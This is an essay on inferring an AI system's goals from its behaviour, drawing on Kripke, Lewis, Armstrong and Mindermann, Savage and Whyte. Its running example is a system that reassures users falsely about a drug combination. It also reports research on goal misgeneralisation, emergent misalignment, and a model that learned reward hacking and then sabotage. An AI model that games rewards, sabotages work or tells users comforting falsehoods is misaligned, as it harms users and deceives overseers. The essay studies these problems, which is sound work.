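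Guardo finds this promising, and engineers could test something similar by giving the answering system a very long sum one column at a time. This matters little to the company, though, because two rules that differ only on questions too long for the system to accept will never require different outputs in use.

Mistakes are a much bigger problem. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that he means addition and gets it wrong, but if he means whatever function his answers follow, he means a strange function for which 28 is correct. Boghossian makes the same point about "horse". Jones is disposed to call certain cows horses on a dark night, so the simple dispositional theory implies that her word "horse" means "horse or cow" and that she can never misapply it.

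The answering system is disposed to tell users that the two medicines are safe together. If its objective is to output whatever it is disposed to output, this answer fulfils the objective, and so does every other answer it gives. This definition is better than the two-sentence circle in one way, because it gives different objectives to systems that behave differently, but nothing a system does would count as a mistake.

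### Which dispositions count

The natural repair is to count only some of the dispositions. Boghossian says the theory must then identify a property, which he calls M, that belongs to all and only the dispositions to use a word correctly, and must describe M without using the notions of meaning or correctness.

Defining M as "what the system would output in ideal conditions" is inferentially circular if ideal conditions are those in which the system answers correctly, because nobody could recognize those conditions without already knowing the correct answers.

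Warren tries to describe the right conditions in neutral terms. He proposes that Jones means addition by "plus" if she gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, and if checking and rechecking tends to bring her back to the same answer. A situation is normal if nothing inside or outside her is interfering with her thinking, such as drunkenness, exhaustion or mind-altering chemicals in the air. These conditions don't refer to what "plus" means, but they do rely on a notion of how her mind is meant to function, which Warren takes to depend on the mind's history.

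Engineers could apply a similar test to the answering system without knowing the right answer to any question. They would check that the weights are undamaged, that the question arrived ungarbled, and that repeated runs nearly always give the same answer. If the system passes these checks and still tells users in 99 runs out of 100 that the medicines are safe together, then by Warren's standard this answer belongs to the rule the system follows. That conclusion might be right about the system's acquired goal, if it learned to reassure people, but it is plainly wrong about the intended objective.

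The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different objection. Jones might mean a function like quus and still always give the sum when sober and careful, in which case all her answers for large numbers would be mistakes. There are infinitely many such functions, and it is hard to see how a description of normal situations could exclude them all without stipulating that Jones means addition. This seems a little unfair to Warren, because the objection works only for someone who already doubts his theory. The theory implies that a person whose careful answers are always sums thereby means addition, so nobody could be in the position described.

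Guardo has an argument that avoids this weakness. He grants for the sake of argument that the dispositions Warren selects match addition perfectly. But Jones also has dispositions to give other answers when she is drunk or tired, and these are just as real, so Warren has to explain why only the sober ones determine what "plus" means. He can't say that the sober answers are the right ones, because that would be circular. 125 is the right answer only if "plus" means addition, and according to the theory it means addition only because the sober dispositions determine its meaning.

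Guardo then asks whether ideal conditions could justify the choice. If Jones lived as long as she needed to and had enough extra brain matter to grasp any number, she might always give the sum, but she doesn't have that disposition now. Similarly, a diamond cup isn't fragile just because it would break if someone first gave it the structure of glass. If Jones instead kept her own brain and had a long life with endless paper and pencils, the dispositions would be hers, but some people would still make mistakes however much paper they had. A philosopher might look for another description of the conditions that avoids both problems, but the only reason to prefer it would be that it yields addition, which again presupposes that "plus" means addition. The conditions in which people usually speak don't help much either, because in those conditions people give no answer to sums with huge numbers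 and wrong answers to some sums with smaller but still very large numbers.

A company that defined its system's objective by ideal conditions would have the same problem. If the conditions include a network a thousand times larger, the definition describes a different system. If they include unlimited time and reference books, it describes the right system, but that system may still misread the entry on the two medicines every time. The engineers could also reword the question until the answer came out true and call that wording ideal. There is nothing wrong with doing this, but they would then be defining the objective by truth rather than by the system's outputs.

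One way to pick out conditions without circularity is to choose them for prediction. A company that wants to predict what its users will see has a good reason to consider the conditions of ordinary use and ignore exotic ones. But this gives the company only a prediction of the system's outputs, which will include bad advice as well as good.

Kripke thought that even a perfect set of dispositions would leave a gap of this kind, because dispositions concern what Jones will answer and not what she should answer, given what she means by "plus". Boghossian is less sure. If someone could show, without begging the question, that the chosen dispositions are those of a mind working properly, he thinks the "should" might just be the difference between how Jones would then respond and how she actually responds. He still concluded in 1989 that facts about meaning can't be reduced to facts of any other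 kind. Kripke had called that view desperate because it leaves the nature of these facts a mystery. The view would allow for a fact about what designers mean by "true answers", but it gives an investigator no way to examine a trained system and work out what goal it has acquired.

### Natural rules and simple ones

Most people's first reaction to quus is that it is a silly rule and that nobody goes on in the same way by switching to 5. David Lewis argued in 1983 that this reaction is correct if one accepts a theory on which some properties are more natural than others, in that the things that have them really are alike. Having unit electric charge is perfectly natural. Being green is less so, but more natural than being "grue", which applies to things that are green before a certain date and blue afterwards. Adding is likewise more natural than quadding, which is "worse by a disjunction".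 On Lewis's view, when a speaker's use of a word fits several candidate meanings, the word has the most natural one.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian sees no notion of naturalness that would cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Another objection is that Lewis's account makes it hard to explain how Jones knows what she means by "plus" without comparing hypotheses about her past answers. This objection has little force for an AI system's acquired goal, since investigators do have to compare hypotheses. It has more force for the intended objective, because the designers of the answering system knew they wanted true answers before they had any outputs to interpret.

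Machine learning has its own version of the idea. Many rules fit the training record, but a trained system gives only one answer to a new question, or one set of probabilities, so the training procedure must in effect favour some rules over others. Engineers can also add a preference on purpose. A common method is to minimize

loss(w) + λ × (the sum of the squares of the weights),

where the number λ sets how heavily large weights count against a solution. The hope is that the procedure will settle on a simple rule and that the simple rule will be the intended one.

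To speak of simple rules one needs a measure of simplicity. The standard theoretical one is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, points out that this length is fixed only up to a constant, which depends on the machine that runs the program. For a rule f and two programming languages A and B,

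|K_A(f) − K_B(f)| ≤ c,

where c depends on A and B but not on f. It is roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

In most programming languages addition takes a few symbols, and quus takes a few more because it needs a test for numbers of 57 and above. In a language with a built-in instruction for quus and none for addition, quus would be shorter. The difference in length between the two rules is small, and c can easily exceed it, so the inequality doesn't establish that addition is simpler in any absolute sense. By contrast, a rule that departs from addition in a million randomly chosen places has an enormous shortest program in every language that has a translator of reasonable length. Simplicity therefore works fairly well for excluding rules with many random exceptions, but it is a poor guide for choosing between two short rules, and "give true answers"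 and "give answers that raters will believe" may both be short.

Lewis would say that the world itself makes some properties more natural, whatever language anyone uses, and his solution depends on that claim. An engineer who relies on simplicity doesn't have to believe it. She has to believe that what she wants is simple for the particular network that she is training, which is a claim about the network and can turn out false. In the parable of the tanks, brightness was far simpler than tank type for a network that received the brightness of each point in a photograph. (Lewis's theory would not have rescued the army either, because brightness is surely a more natural property than being a Soviet tank.)

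A network's preference for certain rules helps explain why it behaves as it does, whereas Lewis's preference for natural properties is part of what makes an interpretation correct. If training had produced a system that answers 5 to 68 + 57, the engineers would learn that their network favoured quus, but not whether 5 was the answer they had asked for.

Simplicity also matters because systems with the same outputs can work very differently inside. Choi compares a table of stored answers with an algorithm. A table for multiplying single digits needs 100 entries, or about 700 bits, and must grow to cover longer numbers, while one short algorithm handles numbers of any length. Within the table's range, both give the same answers. Choi concludes that only the algorithm "knows" multiplication. Even if that use of the word is doubtful, inspecting the two systems would give someone a reason to expect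 different answers outside that range.

Kripke also argued that any real machine can break down, and that what counts as a breakdown depends on what its designer intended. This is a fair point about a pocket calculator, but nobody designed the answering system's weights. Its engineers did intend a certain result. If they count the medicine answer as a malfunction, they are judging it by the objective they intended, which doesn't show whether the system fell short of a goal of its own.

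### The same code with a different request

Researchers have seen trained systems behave unexpectedly in new situations. In an early example from 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what the designers were rewarding. Running to the right and fetching the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, just as adding and quadding would have.

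A 2025 study of language models by Betley and colleagues bears more directly on the definition by past outputs. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they took several models that already behaved acceptably and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on a narrow set of examples. In these examples, the assistant supplied code with security vulnerabilities. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise objectionable answers to general questions. Researchers now call this effect emergent misalignment. It was strongest in GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model from Alibaba.

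Betley and colleagues also ran two comparisons. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. The effect was also absent in models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for an innocent reason, such as teaching people about security. The assistant was still supplying insecure code in that training data, but the request was different.

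The request could matter because it changes which rules an answer fits. When a user asks for ordinary code and gets code with a hidden flaw, the exchange fits a rule such as "harm the user" but not "do what the user asks". When the user has asked for flawed code for a class, the same sort of answer is helpful. The comparison can't settle whether the models represent anything like these rules. But anyone who had kept only the assistant's outputs would have had no way to predict which models would start behaving maliciously.

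Other researchers have since turned this into a technique called inoculation prompting. During fine-tuning, they add to each request an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, and they remove the instruction after training. Models trained this way tend to show less of the behaviour in later use than models trained on the same answers without the instruction. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks to collect reward went on to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. When the researchers told the model during training that this cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour did not develop.

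These results count against any definition that refers only to outputs and not to what prompted them. They are weaker than Kripke's argument, in which the sceptic describes two rules that agree on every question and answer so far. In the insecure-code comparison, the two groups of models had different questions, so it is not very surprising that they behaved differently on new cases. A company that defines its objective by questions and answers together can accept these results.

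A closer parallel to Kripke's case is that insecure code had a stronger effect on some models than on others. If the fine-tuning examples were the same, the same questions and answers led to different behaviour on new questions in different models. Some of the difference may come from the fine-tuning method, since researchers can't fine-tune a commercial model such as GPT-4o in quite the same way as one whose weights they can download. But each model also started with its own weights from earlier training, and those very likely made a difference too.

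None of this supports the sceptic's further claim that there is no fact about which rule a system follows. If the models differed because of their earlier weights, then facts about the systems helped determine how they responded to new questions. Someone with those weights, the fine-tuning examples and the training procedure could in principle have predicted each model's response to any question. But they would still need a reason for calling some of those responses mistakes. The same answer, wrongly telling a user that two medicines are safe together, could come from a system that aims to help but has inaccurate information about pharmacology, or from one that has accurate information but aims to please.

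## Defining goals and beliefs together from behaviour

Someone who knew what the answering system would output for every possible question, wording and attached document still couldn't tell whether its advice about the two medicines came from a false belief or from an aim to comfort people. If a user attached a leaflet warning against the combination and the answer stayed the same, the system could be aiming to comfort people, or it could be truthful and not believe leaflets.

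Behaviourism holds that statements about minds are really statements about what people are disposed to do. Peter Geach and Roderick Chisholm each objected in 1957 that defining a belief this way requires mentioning desires, which must in turn be defined by mentioning beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates the problem with Gene, who believes that it is going to rain. A behaviourist might define this belief as a disposition to take an umbrella, but Gene leaves his at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. The behaviourist can add "if he wants to stay dry" to the definition. But wanting to stay dry makes people take umbrellas only if they believe that it may rain and that umbrellas help, so the definition of this desire has to mention those beliefs.

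Schlosser reports in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable* that there is wide agreement that this circularity is the most devastating problem for behaviourism. Bealer quotes the philosopher Gilbert Harman: "There is no noncircular way to specify the relevant dispositions."

Experimental psychologists had avoided the problem without solving it. They kept their rats well below normal weight and described how food changed the animals' behaviour, so their laws of learning tacitly depended on the rats being hungry. Someone who tests an AI system's knowledge makes a similar assumption. If the system gets a question wrong, the tester concludes that it doesn't know the answer, which follows only if it was trying to answer correctly.

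### Two unknowns at once

The standard solution is to define beliefs and goals together. Frank Ramsey supplied the logical device in the 1920s, and Lewis (1972) applied it to the mind in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*. Lewis introduces the device with a detective who tells the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z murdered Mr. Body, that X was once Body's partner, that Y set a bomb in the attic, and so on. The guests have never heard the names "X", "Y" and "Z", but they understand every other word. If they find that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they must conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

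Here is a similar story about the answering system, with "believe" and "aim" as the new words:

1. Reading that an answer is of a certain kind causes the system to believe that it is of that kind.
2. A request for an answer of a certain kind causes the system to aim at an answer of that kind.
3. Aiming at an answer of a certain kind, and believing that a particular answer is of that kind, together cause the system to output that answer.

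The kinds might be true answers, comforting answers and short answers. The next step is to replace the two new words with variables, X for believing and Y for aiming, and to put "there are" in front:

There are an X and a Y such that, for every answer a and every kind k,

reading that a is of kind k causes X(a, k),

a request for an answer of kind k causes Y(k), and

X(a, k) and Y(k) together cause the system to output a.

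This is the theory's Ramsey sentence. It implies that something fills each role, without naming what does. The last step is to define believing and aiming as the X and the Y of the only pair that meets the three conditions.

The definition is no longer circular, because its conditions use only words that we already understood, such as "reading", "request", "causes" and "output". The role of X still involves Y, but Y is now an unknown, as in a pair of equations. The equation x + y = 10 doesn't determine x or y by itself, but adding x − y = 4 gives x = 7 and y = 3. The definition is eliminable, since we can replace "the system believes that 'yes' is true" with a longer sentence about the only pair that meets the conditions. It is also conservative, because it doesn't guarantee that any such pair exists. If no pair fits exactly but one comes close enough, Lewis lets the new words name that pair.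 Otherwise he says that they name nothing, like "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things.

Engineers could apply the definition without first deciding what the system wants. Suppose that reading "yes is the comforting answer" always produces one pattern of activity in the network, that a request for comfort produces another, and that the two patterns together produce the output "yes". If these patterns and their counterparts for other answers and other kinds of answer are the only things that fill the roles in the definition, they are the system's beliefs and aims. The engineers can then look for the patterns when the system gives its answer about the medicines. If they find the pattern for aiming at comfort, they can conclude that the answer was not a mistake given the system's aim, even though it was bad by the engineers' standards.

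However, the variables stand for states inside the system that cause its outputs, so this is no longer a definition by outputs alone. Schlosser argues that behaviourists can use Ramsey sentences too, by letting the variables stand for whatever underlies a disposition, as a certain molecular structure underlies the fragility of glass. This avoids circularity by letting behaviourism refer to the inside of the system. Lewis (1974) also used more evidence than outputs. He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what would have caused what, and asked how those facts determine Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his sentences.

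### Almost anything can fill a role

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's claim that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Suppose all we know about three things is that some relation holds between the first and the second and between the second and the third, and in no other case. In logic, any list of pairs counts as a relation. A shoe, a lake and a violin therefore fit the description, because we can pair the shoe with the lake and the lake with the violin. We learn from the description only that there are at least three things. Newman concluded that a purely structural description is true of any collection with enough members.

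The toy theory would have the same defect if we also replaced "reading", "causes" and "output" with variables. Lewis's defence was that those words keep their ordinary meanings. He made this point in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), replying to John Winnie, who had proved that no scientific theory fits only one set of things. Winnie's proof lets old words such as "bigger than" change meaning when they apply to unobservable things. Lewis saw no reason to allow this. If "causes" means the same inside the network as outside it, a shoe and a lake cannot play the roles.

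Keeping the old words fixed doesn't exclude every unwanted candidate. Chat software usually stores the text of the conversation. Let X(a, k) be the presence in the stored text of a statement that a is of kind k, and let Y(k) be the presence of a request for that kind. Reading the statement causes the software to store it, and the stored statement and request together cause the output. So X and Y fill the two roles just as well as the patterns in the network do. Under Lewis's strict rule, if two different pairs fit a theory, its new words name nothing, because each word is supposed to name the only occupant of its role.

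The remedy is to add more to the theory, such as the rule that a system that believes P, and believes that Q follows from P, tends to believe Q. Stored text doesn't satisfy this rule, because it doesn't gain new sentences by inference. Lewis expected common sense to supply many such platitudes about people, and thought it reasonable to hope that only one set of states would satisfy a good theory. But each addition also increases the risk that nothing satisfies the theory, and a language model may well not fit platitudes that people drew from observing one another.

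### The same outputs from opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a result that casts doubt on whether behaviour alone can identify a unique pair. They wrote about machines that infer what people want, but the mathematics applies to any agent. Their model has a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy, or rule for acting. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and biases. An observer who knows the whole policy π has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

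Suppose the policy is to answer "yes" to the question about the medicines. Three very different pairs produce it:

| Planner | Reward for "yes" | Reward for "no" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the highest reward | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Chooses the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | yes |
| Ignores rewards and always answers "yes" | 0 | 0 | yes |

The first system has the goal of saying "yes" and acts on it. The second has the goal of not saying "yes" and always acts against it. The third has no goal but says "yes" anyway. We can extend the table to every question by giving the system's actual output a value of 1 in the first case, −1 in the second and 0 in the third. Observing more outputs cannot tell us which pair of goal and behaviour rule is correct, because all three pairs predict the same output for every question.

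The obvious reply is that the second and third descriptions are perverse, and that one should prefer the simplest. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this doesn't help, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest program, which is Kolmogorov complexity again. Take the shortest pair that yields the policy. A short extra program can run its planner on its reward function and so obtain π, and another can turn π into any row of the table. In symbols,

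K(any row of the table) ≤ K(the simplest pair) + c,

where c is the length of the extra programs. The three rows are therefore always among the simplest pairs, give or take c. The same reasoning applies to a sensible pair (p, R) and its reversal, in which −p is the planner that treats every reward function as p would treat its negative. Producing one from the other takes only two minus signs, so

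|K(−p, −R) − K(p, R)| ≤ c.

Both inequalities assume a programming language in which such elementary steps are short. Someone could design a language that gives the right pair the shortest description, but they would need to know the right pair first.

Armstrong and Mindermann also believe, but do not prove, that the sensible description of a person is much longer than the perverse ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. Their evidence is that human biases are full of detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits affected how much people would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A full description of human planning would have to include such facts. For a chess program, which searches for moves with a high score, the sensible description may be as short as the perverse ones, so a preference for simplicity might not favour either.

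A wrong inference about the goal can have serious consequences for anyone who acts on it. The regret of a policy π under a reward function R is V*_R − V_R(π), where V*_R is the most reward any policy could earn under R and V_R(π) is what π earns. Armstrong and Mindermann use an existing theorem that, whatever policy a helper adopts, some reward function gives it at least half of the greatest possible regret. Since every reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour, the helper can't rule that one out.

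Looking inside the system rules out some candidates. If engineers find a component that assigns 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no", and another that selects the larger number, the system doesn't ignore rewards. But someone could still interpret the numbers as how much the system dislikes each answer, and the selector as choosing the answer it dislikes more. To exclude this reading, we have to assume that systems tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a normative assumption. People often agree about what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share many such assumptions.

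The third sentence of the toy theory is such an assumption. It excludes the reversed pair, because a system that hated comforting answers wouldn't choose an answer for being comforting. Lewis's method therefore resolves the problem shown in the table, but only by relying on the theory we put in. This isn't circular, since we can state the third sentence without knowing what any particular system wants. But two investigators who start from different theories can assign different goals to the same system and both be following the method correctly.

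### MetaEthical.AI

In the project MetaEthical.AI, June Ku tries to work out a definition of this kind in full detail, in order to give an AI system an ethical goal by extracting people's values from their brains. Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of every adult brain in it. Ku's program uses these to look for the decision algorithm that a brain implements, which consists of degrees of belief, preferences, and rules for updating and acting on them. Ku wrote the whole definition as computer code and reported that about 42% of its procedures had automated tests.

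A later outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, lists the conditions on the algorithm. The central one is a translation f from brain states to states of the algorithm for which two routes lead to the same place:

f(the brain's next state) = the algorithm's next state, starting from f(the brain's present state).

An algorithm passes the test if letting the brain run and then translating its state into the algorithm's gives the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm. Among the algorithms that pass, the best one greatly compresses the brain's causal workings, has coherent probabilities, acts rationally on its own preferences and explains as much of the brain as possible.

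Several of these conditions answer the objections to Lewis's method. Compression counts against the arbitrary lists that Newman used, because a translation that pairs states one by one is about as long as the record it translates. Rationality counts against the reversed planner. But both are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and they can conflict. A brain with many biases may have one description that is short and another that makes its owner more rational. Whoever writes the program must decide how much extra length to accept for a gain in rationality, and that decision can change the values the program outputs.

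The method may suit artificial networks better than people, because the company has a copy of every weight in the answering system, while nobody has a complete causal model of a brain. But Ku's definition also requires a model of the world, since it determines what a belief is about from the belief's causal and logical links to sensory input. Success semantics requires a similar model, because it identifies what a belief is about through the actions that succeed when the belief is true. Ku acknowledges that exact Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, so any working version would have to use an approximation.

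### What preferences determine

Decision theory offers a more exact account of what one can recover once one assumes rationality. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, note that researchers often justify describing an agent by a utility function, a scale of how much it values each outcome, by appealing to theorems of this sort. The best known is Leonard Savage's, from 1954. Savage started from an agent's preferences among acts, where an act determines an outcome for each possible state of the world. If the preferences satisfy his axioms, there are a probability P for the states and a utility u for the outcomes such that the agent prefers the act f with the greater value of

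the sum, over all states s, of P(s) × u(f(s)).

P is unique, and u is unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales. So one set of preferences determines both the agent's beliefs and its desires. We can infer the beliefs from the agent's choices between bets. If it prefers a bet that pays a prize if the medicines are safe to one that pays the same prize if they are not, it thinks they are more likely to be safe than not.

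Savage's theorem yields a single P because it considers only utilities that are the same in every state. Without that restriction, a difference in desire can again offset a difference in belief. Suppose P gives "safe" and "not safe" a probability of 1/2 each. Another observer could claim that the agent gives them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and that it cares about every prize 3/4 as much if the medicines are safe and 3/2 as much if they aren't. Since 2/3 × 3/4 and 1/3 × 3/2 are both 1/2, the two descriptions produce the same ranking of all acts.

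The axioms are also demanding. The agent must have a preference between any two acts, including impossible ones such as an act that leaves the user in good health even in the state where the combination has poisoned her. Its preferences must be transitive, and outcomes that two acts share must not affect which it prefers. People regularly break that last rule in choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised. A language model that changes its choice when someone lists the same two options in the opposite order doesn't have a stable preference between them.

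Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the corresponding theorem in the 1960s, does without impossible acts. Probabilities and values both attach to propositions, such as "the user is reassured". The value of "A or B", if A and B can't both be true, is the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities:

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

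The agent must rank every proposition except the impossible one, and each must be divisible into finer ones without end. In exchange for its more realistic subject matter, the theorem recovers less. Suppose that no proposition has a value above 1 or below −1, and that the value of a certainty is 0. Then we can replace P and V by

P′(A) = P(A) × (1 + V(A)/2) and V′(A) = V(A) / (1 + V(A)/2),

and the ranking of propositions stays exactly as it was. If P makes it an even chance that the user is reassured, with a value of 1 if she is and −1 if she isn't, P′ puts the chance at 3/4, with values of 2/3 and −2. So even perfectly coherent preferences among all propositions can leave it open whether a system is fairly confident of success or merely thinks it an even chance. The ambiguity disappears only if values have no upper or lower limit.

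Both theorems start from preferences, but an output is evidence of a preference only on the assumption that the system chose it because it preferred it. That assumption fails under the reversed planner. The answering system also chooses only among paragraphs, so it never chooses between most of the items that the theorems require it to rank.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Some researchers ask the more modest question of whether describing a system as pursuing a goal explains its behaviour better than describing it without one. The idea comes from Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which having beliefs and desires means behaving in ways that someone can predict by attributing them. In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues turned this into a calculation that compares the hypothesis that a system is an agent, which picks actions to achieve a goal, with the hypothesis that it is a device,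 which follows an input-output rule. If the two hypotheses are equally likely beforehand, and the observed behaviour has a probability of 0.02 for an agent and 0.005 for a device, the probability that the system is an agent is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.005), or 80%. Xu and Rivera point out that Orseau's group tested the method only in small grid worlds.

Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a related measure in 2024. They take a utility function and calculate how much better it predicts the system's choices than random guessing does, on the assumption that the system pursues it with some degree of reliability and is otherwise as random as possible. Suppose the system chooses between two answers and picks the more comforting one nine times in ten. The measure is then

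0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

The score would be 0 if the system picked the comforting answer half the time, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if it always did. An investigator who doesn't know the goal can try many utility functions and keep the one with the highest score. But the list mustn't include a function that rewards whatever the system outputs, because every system with a fixed output for each question would then get the top score. The investigator has to decide in advance what a goal may be about, for instance the user's mood but not the exact wording of the answer.

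Xu and Rivera instead use the ratio of two probabilities. The first is the probability of getting a given policy by inventing a random reward function and solving for a nearly optimal policy. The second is the probability of getting it by choosing a policy at random. They generated 10,000 miniature worlds, each with ten states and four actions, and trained a classifier to tell solved policies from random ones. The most useful clue was that solved policies stayed in the same state less often. They then fine-tuned versions of a language model on mathematics problems, computing the loss on one word fragment per text in some versions and on all of them in others. A classifier could use the models' internal activity to distinguish the versions, even on a second set of problems. It is doubtful that this measures goals, because the classifier may simply recognize traces of two training methods.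 Xu and Rivera themselves say that the true degree of goal-directedness is difficult to establish.

A causal test by Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2023) better distinguishes goals from habits. They define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. To apply the test, one could tell the answering system that a certain user finds bad news comforting because it ends her uncertainty. If the system aims to comfort, it should now answer "no" for her, but if it has merely learned to say "yes", it should keep doing so. The test changes how outputs affect outcomes, which no record of outputs in ordinary use does. But if the answer stays "yes", goals and beliefs are again hard to separate, because the system may aim to comfort the user and not believe what it read about her.

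### Where to draw the boundary

The result of the causal test also depends on what the investigator counts as part of the system. If the raters started to reward gloomy answers during training, the weights and the policy would end up different, but the same change after training would affect neither. A system that includes the training procedure therefore adapts to the raters, but one that consists only of the finished weights does not.

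Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, generalize this observation. They take four conditions for agency from the literature: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to that goal. They argue that assessing any of the four requires a prior choice. The boundary of a person holding a stick may or may not include the stick. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on the variables chosen for the causal model, and Kenton's group had already conceded that whether their method finds an agent is relative to those variables. Assessing goals requires choosing what counts as having one, since a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be said to have that temperature as its goal, and a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. A policy with a fixed response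 to each input adapts if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change of the policy does. Abel and colleagues call these choices together a reference frame, and conclude that a system has agency only relative to one.

They offer philosophical arguments but no formal proof, and they leave the exact definition of a frame to later work. Their case for boundaries and causal variables is persuasive, but their claim that the choices are arbitrary is less convincing. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, yet traffic police have good reasons to measure it relative to the road. Similarly, an investigator can draw the boundary around the finished weights because those are what users will deal with, which assumes nothing about the system's goal. But if she chooses a boundary because it makes the system's goal match the company's description of it, her choice assumes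 the answer.

Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose by predictive power, in Dennett's spirit. That makes the choice depend on what the investigator already knows. A user who has seen a dozen answers predicts the next one much better after noticing that the system tries to reassure people. Someone who already knew what the system would output in every possible situation could not improve their predictions by attributing a goal to it.

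## Defining a goal by what satisfies it

One can identify a system's goal by asking what would satisfy the system, rather than which goal best predicts its behaviour. For example, hunger makes people look for food, and eating ends the hunger. If an observer can recognize that something has satisfied a person's desire without first knowing what the desire was for, the observer learns the object of that desire and can try to work out the person's beliefs and other desires from there.

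### Ramsey's chicken

The idea goes back to a remark about beliefs in Ramsey and Moore's *Facts and Propositions* (1927). Ramsey considers a chicken that has stopped eating a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. We can say that the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous, and mean only that avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous, so the belief is true when the behaviour is useful. Ramsey applied this only to beliefs as simple as the chicken's and gave a different account of beliefs that people put into words.

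In 1990 the philosopher J. T. Whyte extended it to all beliefs, in a theory called success semantics. On this theory, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions it causes will fulfil the desires behind them. Suppose Ann wants chocolate, and some state of her brain makes her go to the fridge. That state is the belief that there is chocolate in the fridge, because chocolate being in the fridge guarantees that she will get some by going there.

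The theory defines truth by fulfilment, so it must also explain what fulfils a desire. This explanation is circular if it defines a desire's object as what the resulting actions would bring about if the beliefs behind them were true. The two definitions also leave open what Ann wants when she goes to the fridge. She might want chocolate and believe that the fridge contains chocolate, or want milk and believe that it contains milk. Treating beliefs and desires as joint unknowns, as in a Ramsey sentence, removes the circularity but not this ambiguity. Whyte therefore looked for some desires whose objects he could identify without mentioning truth.

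### Whyte's three steps

Bertrand Russell suggested in 1921 that the object of a desire is whatever extinguishes it. But Chandler (2006) notes in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions* that a glass of sour milk can extinguish a desire for food, and a lifetime of failure can extinguish an ambition. In 1991 Whyte added a second condition, reinforcement. Sour milk may end someone's hunger, but it won't make her more inclined to drink sour milk the next time she is hungry.

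Chandler puts the combined definition in a form like this. G is the object of a desire D if and only if

- there is an action A such that D causes A, A causes G, and G makes D go away; and
- D's going away makes D more likely to cause A in future.

Suppose a desire leads Ann to go to the fridge, where she gets chocolate. If the desire then stops, and she is more likely to go to the fridge the next time she has it, it was a desire for chocolate.

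The definition can't cover every desire. If someone wants her body to be cremated, the cremation can't extinguish her desire or reinforce her behaviour, because she will be dead. Whyte calls the desires that the definition does cover "basic" and reaches the others in three steps:

1. Identify the objects of the basic desires by extinction and reinforcement.
2. Use those objects to find the truth conditions of the beliefs that combine with basic desires to cause actions.
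3. Use those truth conditions to find the objects of the remaining desires. The object of such a desire is what its actions are sure to bring about if the beliefs behind them are true.

Chandler objects that this recursion only appears to be well-founded, with the basic desires as its starting point, because finding the truth conditions of beliefs already requires the desires that Whyte promises to explain afterwards. For example, Ann believes that there is chocolate in the fridge. If this belief only ever combines with her desire for chocolate, it can't help us identify another desire. But it might also combine with her wish that her dog should outlive her, and make her put a lock on the fridge, since chocolate is poisonous to dogs. A belief's truth condition has to guarantee the fulfilment of any desire it acts with, so we need to know what would fulfil Ann's wish about the dog, which is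 not a basic desire, before we can say what she believes about the fridge.

The objection shows that Whyte's steps can't be taken in the order he gives, but his project may still be workable. We can still infer from Ann's desire for chocolate that her belief is true only in situations where going to the fridge would get her chocolate. We could then treat the belief's exact truth condition and the object of her wish about the dog as two unknowns, and solve for both using her desire for chocolate as the known quantity. But this gives up the recursion, and there may be more than one solution. Chandler also doubts the principle used for the remaining desires. If Ann's beliefs are true, locking the fridge is sure to keep the dog from the chocolate, but it may be just as sure to annoy her husband, which she doesn't want.

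### Imitation cherries

Whyte himself saw that even basic desires cause problems for this definition. Suppose a woman wants cherries and a friend slips some into her bag without her noticing. She has what she wants, but her desire doesn't end and nothing is reinforced. Conversely, someone who wants real cherries may eat imitation ones that she believes are real, lose the desire and go back to the same stall next time.

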